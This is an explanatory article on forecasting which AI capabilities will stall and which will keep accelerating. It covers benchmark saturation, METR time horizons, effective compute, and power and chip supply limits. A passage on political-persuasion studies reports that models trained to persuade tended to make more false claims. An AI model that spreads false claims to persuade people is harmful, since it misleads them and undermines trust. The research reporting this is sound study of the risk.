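# Forecasting which AI capabilities will hit physical or economic limits while others keep accelerating

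## What it means for one AI capability to stall while another accelerates

A single forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and when, is of limited use because their abilities improve at very different speeds and do not all depend on the same things. For example, a shortage of electricity could slow nearly all of them, while a shortage of laboratory time would hold back drug discovery but not theorem proving.

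AI capabilities were widely uneven in late 2026. AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. They had also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups in the proof-checking language Lean. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists both results. Yet robots still trailed people at ordinary physical work, and AI systems did worse on long office tasks without an answer key than the proofs might suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate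 Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) put the leading models at 65% on average.

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it by subtracting the human average from the model's score on each task and dividing by the human standard deviation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a visual reasoning test. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47. The profile therefore became smoother in one generation, mostly because visual reasoning improved. But the competition has only 15 questions, and a perfect paper would have scored about 2.5, so the mathematics score had almost no room left to rise.

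Jaggedness describes how AI abilities differ in level at one date. A forecaster also needs to know how fast each ability is improving, because a weak one can be improving fast while a superhuman one is stuck. This requires tracking the capability frontier over time, which is the best performance any AI system has reached on a kind of task at a given date.

### How developers build and run the systems

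Most leading models begin with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict each next piece of a huge body of human-made text and other data. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. Fine-tuning then trains the model to follow instructions. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

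Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model runs. Developers can increase inference compute by letting a model reason at length before it answers, or by generating many attempts and searching through them. This can improve a capability without a larger model, but each answer costs more.

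Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so it already favours abilities that can be checked quickly. A program can check a formal proof or run the tests on a piece of code, but nobody has an equally quick check for a new research direction. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, extended its tests to more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), even while some other capabilities kept growing exponentially.

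### What counts as saturation

Saturation is a lasting fall in a capability's rate of improvement caused by a limit. A few months without progress between model releases don't qualify, because the slowdown is temporary. When every model scores 100% on a test, the test can no longer measure improvement, but the underlying ability may still be improving.

Sometimes the task itself has a ceiling. No system can predict a fair coin flip correctly more than half the time on average, and Genewein and colleagues note that no one can simulate complex weather precisely over long periods. Better models can approach such a ceiling but can't pass it, however much their developers spend.

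In other cases, a capability could still improve, but it needs more text, chips or laboratory results than anyone can supply. Progress resumes when the supply grows or someone finds a substitute.

A capability can also stall because further gains cost more than they are worth. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record in his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Propellers gave way to jets and then to ramjets, which topped out at around 3,500 km/h, and no one had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Something similar has started among AI buyers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Paid effort then goes to other capabilities, though the neglected ones may still improve by accident, as when a developer improves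 a model for chip designers and its letter-writing also gets better.

A forecaster who confuses a true ceiling with a price barrier will get the length of the stall wrong. A true ceiling is permanent, but a price barrier may last only a few years because the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, according to an estimate by Genewein and colleagues.

### Why early data cannot locate the bend

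Growth that meets a limit often traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The textbook version is the logistic equation,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right),$$

where $y$ is the current level, $k$ the initial growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. When $y$ is 1% of $L$, the bracket equals 0.99 and the growth is exponential for any practical purpose. At half of $L$ the bracket has dropped to 0.5, and the curve bends: from there on, each year adds less than the year before. Multiplying out gives $ky - ky^2/L$, an exponential minus a correction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the correction as a term that starts very small and eventually dominates.

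$L$ is hard to forecast because it appears only in the correction. In the invented example below, every quantity starts at 1 and would double each period if nothing limited it.

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three periods, the readings for the first two ceilings differ by about 6%, although the ceilings differ tenfold. Ordinary measurement error would be larger than this gap. By the time the columns separate clearly, the lower curve is already close to where it bends.

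*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited, noise-free data from below that point would not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of a million. Some limits on AI plausibly work like this. A finite stock of training text does not slow developers while there is text to spare, so a smooth trend in model performance is weak evidence about how much text remains.

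Sandberg and colleagues also find that fitted S-curves tend to err by placing the bend close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Predictions of peak oil have had this problem for decades. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues usually advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, though this fails when the slowdown begins abruptly.

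METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a single S-curve to METR's results for 15 frontier models and placed the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the next model released after the analysis scored above the curve. Claude Mythos Preview then scored above 16 hours, where METR's tests stop being reliable; The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

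The S-curve's far smaller squared error was not a fair reason to prefer it to METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the raw horizons, so the few newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominated the fit. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives each doubling the same weight. METR also argues in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimated ceilings.

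Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast, and part of their argument holds even though the date was wrong. They model capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. While one factor flattens, the other climbs, so the product can look like a single exponential until the last factor bends. On this view, the trend continues only as long as people keep finding new factors. Their fit put the bend in reasoning at June 2026. METR's November update showed no general slowdown, but five months after that date is too soon to rule one out.

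If the curve isn't enough to make the forecast, the forecaster has to study the process behind it, such as how much text exists, how fast power stations are built, and how long an experiment takes. For someone who knows nothing about the process, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. Dating the trend from 2019 gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Dating the current trend from the first reasoning models in late 2024 gives about two years.

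### Effective compute

The best-studied part of the process is computation. Genewein and colleagues break its growth into three rates. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as owning three times as many chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these algorithmic gains, and so it grows by

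$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

times a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10.

All of these numbers are uncertain, and the errors multiply. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold a year. If investment stopped growing and nothing else changed, the rate would fall to 4.5-fold. Over three years, effective compute would grow about 90-fold at the low rate, 1,400-fold at the central one and 11,000-fold at the high one. Even the low rate is fast, so a halt in investment growth would not by itself freeze AI progress.

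The rate at which effective compute translates into ability is unknown. If each equal step in a skill takes ten times the compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress, whereas a skill that improves in proportion to compute would grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues leave open where AI will fall between these cases, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for every skill. The estimates of algorithmic progress come largely from image recognition, language and other benchmark tasks, and the same research may improve a robot's grip much less.

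### Shared inputs and particular limits

Every AI capability depends on chips, electricity and capital. When one of these runs short, progress slows for all capabilities, though perhaps not evenly, because developers will give scarce chips to the most profitable uses. Other limits affect only one kind of work, such as the months a clinical trial takes or the lack of a quick way to grade a research plan. These narrower limits produce the uneven pattern of late 2026, in which one capability improves quickly while another barely improves on the same hardware.

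Progress in a capability depends mainly on its binding limit, the constraint that currently holds it back. Relaxing any other constraint would change little. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 candidate molecules a day and a laboratory can test 20. Doubling the chips would yield 2,000 proposals, but the laboratory could still test only 20, so it is the binding limit. Better proposals would still help. If the laboratory expands to 5,000 tests a day, the number of proposals becomes the binding limit, and adding chips helps. Binding limits often change like this, so a forecast that names one should also name the one likely to follow.

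Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- too little good training data
- demand for money, chips and energy that outgrows supply
- pretrained neural networks proving insufficient
- research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out
- an "abstraction barrier", if systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones
- an evaluation problem, if graders cannot keep up with superhuman systems
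- deliberate slowdown, through regulation or public backlash

They pair each with forces that might counter it and treat its eventual size as an open question.

To avoid explaining a stall that never happened, a forecaster first checks whether the capability has stopped improving or whether scores have only reached the top of the test's range. The forecaster then considers electricity, chips and money, which affect the pace of every capability, and how much slower growth in compute would delay this one. The next checks cover narrower limits: whether training data will run out, whether anyone can grade success cheaply, and how much of the work must wait for physical processes. The forecaster compares cost with value last, because data, grading and waiting all affect the price.

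## Has the capability stalled, or only the test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and no model can score above 100%. An ability that improves at a steady pace will therefore seem to slow down once the best models run out of questions to get wrong. The usual description is a logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The score follows the same S-curve as before, but the ceiling is now set by the test rather than by a limit on the ability.

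In this invented example, capability grows by the same amount every year, enough to raise $\alpha(C-D)$ by 2.

| Year | $\alpha(C-D)$ | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 |

The scores make progress look fast in years 2 and 3 and stalled by year 5, though the pace never changed. A forecaster can undo most of the distortion by converting each score to log-odds, $\ln(\text{score}/(1-\text{score}))$, which gives back the second column. But this stops working near the top, where a few answers can change the result. On a test of 200 questions, only about three answers separate 98.2% from 99.8%. Errors in the answer key add to the problem. If 3% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and the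 log-odds flatten too.

### How many benchmarks are full

Researchers often call a benchmark "saturated" when it no longer separates the best models. The term describes the test, so "full" is less confusing. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get $R$, then computed an index $S = e^{-R^2}$. The index approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60.

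That count depends on how the error formula treats the number of questions. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number to stop the largest from dominating. For a test with 400 questions, where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 91%, the formula uses 20 and gives an index of 0.78, which is "high". Using all 400 would give 0.007, which is in the lowest category. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for the real benchmarks using the full number of questions, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are full.

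A high index doesn't show that the models have mastered the task, either, because five models that all score around 30% also get an index near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Flaws in the test can also cause it. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, contains checks that reject working solutions.

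Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors that a benchmark was saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Scores on an old, short test will probably flatten early, whether or not the ability it measures is still improving.

A saturated test still provides some information, because two models can reach the same right answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge's pairwise comparisons of records of correct solutions to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of that from a baseline that assumes each new model equals the average of its predecessors. That baseline is easy to beat, since new models are usually better. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated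 the first reasoning models of early 2025, when a forecaster would have needed accurate predictions.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

When a test is saturated, developers usually write a harder one, which breaks the series of scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit the logistic formula above to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Because some models took both an easy and a hard test, the two tests can be placed on one scale, and an old model can be compared with a new one even when no single test suits both.

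On this scale the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows no sign of a general stall. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

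A combined score could easily miss a stall in one capability because it reduces each model to a single number. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and fell short on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. If image understanding stopped improving while coding improved quickly, the combined score could keep rising. A forecaster can instead combine only tests of one ability, but this requires enough models that have been tested on several of them.

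False alarms are also common. When Ho and colleagues used their method to search for accelerations in simulated steady progress, it found one 38% of the time on average. They did not run the equivalent test for slowdowns, so a single bend in the series is not proof of a stall.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon replaces the percentage score with a length of time, which has no upper bound. The chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

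$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how strongly length predicts failure. On METR's original software tasks, $\beta$ averaged about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months. No domain's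 horizon was clearly growing more slowly than exponentially.

METR warned that public benchmarks favour tasks that are cheap to run and score, and that people may build them in areas where they expect progress. Measuring capability by task length also fails where length doesn't predict difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, because answering takes few steps however long the video is.

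A time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but it still needs tasks that the best model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Understanding AI explains that the interval is so wide because METR places a model's horizon between the tasks it can do and those it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. METR's November 2026 update therefore added much longer tasks. The frontier had not stalled on software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

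The scale is uneven, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 earlier tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would seem to progress quickly through the two-to-30-minute range and then slow down. The human times are also uncertain, because METR used an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts for 29% of the tasks.

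This uncertainty affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the errors in human task times through the calculation and found that they could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which matters more for detecting a stall, changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this bias remains untested.

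The larger doubt is whether tidy tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Test scores can therefore keep rising at the same pace while the capability lags in use, whereas a full benchmark causes the opposite error by hiding progress.

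### The jaggedness index

Neither of these measures compares abilities with one another. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues does, using the distances from human performance described earlier. With $z_i$ for the distance on task $i$, the index is the spread of these values:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

The index $J$ is zero when a model is equally far above or below people on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's values are 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning. Each is about 1.50 from their mean of 0.49, so $J$ is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's values are 2.29 and 0.47, so its $J$ is 0.91.

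With two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between them, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. If we add an invented third task on which both models score −2, such as folding laundry with a robot arm, the index now rises from 1.70 to 1.76 between the same two models, indicating more jaggedness. The gap was also likely to close whatever happened to mathematical ability, because scores on the mathematics test were already near the maximum. Morris and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration of the method, and it isn't evidence that AI is becoming more even. Using more tasks wouldn't remove the ceiling, because they suggest clipping all values at a limit such as 3, above which the index can't register further progress.

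### Where the task itself may have a ceiling

If models' scores level off well below a test's maximum, the task itself may be the reason. Weather forecasting is the classic example, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small-scale errors double faster than large ones, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total extension stays finite. If errors always doubled at the same rate, each halving would add the same amount of time, and better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely.

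The traditional estimate of the limit on weather forecasting is about two weeks. Using detailed simulations, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that a tenfold cut in the initial error would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model, so that its forecasts throughout 2020 best matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

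This method can't produce real forecasts, because the adjustment uses the future weather. It was meant to show what near-perfect starting data would allow, but part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's faults. In another model, Pangu-Weather, the same starting conditions cut the error by only 21% at best. Selz and Craig also found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. If GraphCast has the same defect, it will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. There is very probably a limit to how far ahead day-by-day forecasts can reach, but where it lies is less certain than the two-week figure suggests.

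The ceiling is harder to locate for forecasts of world events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), adjusted for question difficulty. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. These figures predate every model released in 2026, so they don't measure the current gap.

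Suppose an event has an 80% chance given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster would say 80% and expect a Brier score of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ on that question. The best possible score on a test is the average of these expected scores across its questions. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody knows how far that score lies below the superforecasters' 0.081, and matching them would not mean reaching it. Models may also find evidence that people miss, which would change the probabilities.

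Political persuasion shows that a ceiling can apply to one method rather than to the capability itself. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how 720 messages written by 24 models on ten US political issues affected 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the best models already did almost every time.

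*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, instead had 19 models talk with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 issues. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Training a model specifically to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts raised it by as much as 27%, while ten times the training compute added only about 1.6 percentage points. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims. Model size had looked like a limit because the earlier experiment varied little else. Persuasion must have some limit, since people can change their minds only so far and many would end the conversation outside a paid study, but neither experiment found it.

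### Calling a stall too early

Forecasters have more often predicted slowdowns that didn't happen than missed real ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Measured in odds, which undo the S-curve in percentage scores, the September result was 33 times the forecast for the end of 2026.

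Progress also beat forecasts on other measures. Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

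Todd attributes the misses to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but many of the forecasts were halfway between the new pace and the old one, as though the faster trend would fade. Todd had also read small gains on a hard test as small progress. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds. Cotra made a milder version of the first mistake in January 2026, with a median forecast of 24 hours for the year-end software horizon. That was only slightly above the long-run trend, and by March it already looked too low.

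A false stall usually becomes apparent when models that tied on the old test get clearly different scores on a harder one. A claim that the capability itself has stalled is more convincing when the log-odds stay flat across several generations of models on a test that still has many sound questions unsolved.

But the record doesn't justify raising every forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to 75%. Todd found that AI company leaders' forecasts were also somewhat too early. Forecasters most underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

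## When could electricity, chips and money slow every capability?

By December 2026, the growth of compute had not stopped for lack of chips, electricity or money. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 and looked set to grow about as fast in 2026. Growth will probably slow between about 2028 and 2031, more likely for lack of money than for lack of electricity.

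A forecaster can estimate how fast an input allows compute to grow by multiplying the growth in the input's quantity by the growth in compute per unit. If data centres get twice as much electricity in a year and chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy, compute can grow 2.8-fold. For money, the two factors are total spending and the compute that a dollar buys. Compute can grow only as fast as the input with the smallest product allows.

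### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep quadrupling the size of their largest training runs every year until 2030. At that rate, the largest runs would reach $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. For each input, Epoch estimated how much would exist by 2030, how much of it one developer could get, and how large a run that amount would support.

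The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Its 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the best available at the time, needed 27 megawatts (MW) including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

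$$27\text{ MW}\times\frac{5{,}000}{4\times2\times3}\approx 5{,}600\text{ MW}$$

Epoch rounded this to 6 gigawatts (GW), more than seven times what the city of San Diego uses on average.

Epoch expected US data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. One company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single training run, which gives about 8 GW. The uncertainty range was 2 to 45 GW. The median projection for chip production would support a larger run, of $9\times10^{29}$ FLOP. Epoch therefore concluded that runs of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP were feasible, and that power would limit them before chips, training data or communication delays within the run did. It did not predict that anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

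Supply has since grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW by the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If power is split the same way, the United States already had about 22 GW, compared with the 30 GW that Epoch expected it to have in 2030.

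Chip supply is ahead too. Epoch measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' computing power. The 2030 run would need almost 20 million, so if one lab could get a fifth of the world's supply, about 100 million would have to exist. Manufacturers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total tripled each year, it would pass 100 million in mid-2027. It is harder to tell whether training runs have kept to the trend, because Epoch has little data on the leading closed models after early 2025.

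### Electricity

The largest AI data centre in August 2024 had 237 MW for its computing hardware. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record had doubled every ten months since. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the November record as 1,037 MW, at the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI also reported that record computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months. Record power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and record computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing capacity relative to power grew 1.4-fold a year. This agrees with Epoch's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

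The International Energy Agency (IEA) used satellite images to track data centres built specifically for AI and found in 2026 that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months, or grown about 2.1-fold a year. Multiplied by 1.4, that growth allows compute to increase 2.9-fold a year, close to the tripling that Epoch estimated from chip sales.

| Assumption about power | Growth in power per year | Growth in compute per year |
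|---|---|---|
| Construction continues at the recent pace | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| Electricity use follows the IEA's projection to 2030 | 1.25× | 1.7× |
| No new power at all | 1.0× | 1.4× |

The middle row comes from the IEA's projection that AI-focused data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. This implies a sharp slowdown, since their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the next few years but sees room for more after 2030.

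The best-known bottleneck is the American grid. Before a power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator simulates its effect on the network and decides which upgrades the connection requires. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Operators take requests in order of arrival, so a speculative project can hold up a useful one. When a project withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it.

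Sources disagree about whether the United States lacks generation or only the means to deliver it. Works in Progress argues that delivery is the problem, and the backlog of proposed power projects supports this. Mills (2026) reports in *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* that Goldman Sachs counts about 2,600 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect to the grid, more than twice what the grid now has. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, so much of this capacity will never be built. If they withdrew the same share of the current requests, about 730 GW would remain, still far more than AI needs.

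There are also signs of a real shortage of generation. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts that it will not meet demand in summer 2028, and PJM, the largest US grid operator, failed to buy enough future capacity in 2025. The queue for grid connections is part of the cause, because plants that would relieve these shortages are waiting in it.

Existing plants could also supply more. Grids are built for peaks that last a few hours a year, and 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report finding that roughly 100 GW of data centres could connect in the near term without new power plants or grid upgrades. The data centres would have to cut their demand, or switch to batteries and generators, whenever the rest of the grid peaks. The evidence suggests that power delivery is the present constraint, but the spare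 capacity would not last long. If US AI capacity was 22 GW at the end of 2025 and kept growing 2.1-fold a year, it would need another 100 GW by spring 2028.

Some developers generate their own power instead. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030. On-site gas is an awkward substitute because a site without grid backup needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Turbine orders had also already risen by 70% in 2025. Only about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building.

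Long queues for power are a poor guide to how much capacity will open. In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* described waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia and technology companies that could not power all the chips they owned. Both may have been true, but the size of the largest site still more than doubled within a year, mostly because companies built elsewhere. Forecasters who rely on queue lengths should check them against the capacity that opens.

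### Chips and their efficiency

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch's 2024 study identified this memory, and the packaging that joins it to the processor, as the main constraints on chip production. A shortage developed in the six months before the IEA's 2026 report, and the IEA expects it to last through at least 2027. Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in 2026, a sign that demand for compute exceeded supply.

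A memory shortage slows the growth in the number of chips, but manufacturers can build more production lines or convert those that make ordinary memory. The energy efficiency of chips has a firmer limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, according to Landauer's principle in thermodynamics. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about $2\times10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second, or $3.5\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation has to erase 1,000 bits. The chip then uses more than 100,000 times the minimum energy, and efficiency improving at 40% a year would take about 35 years to reach that minimum.

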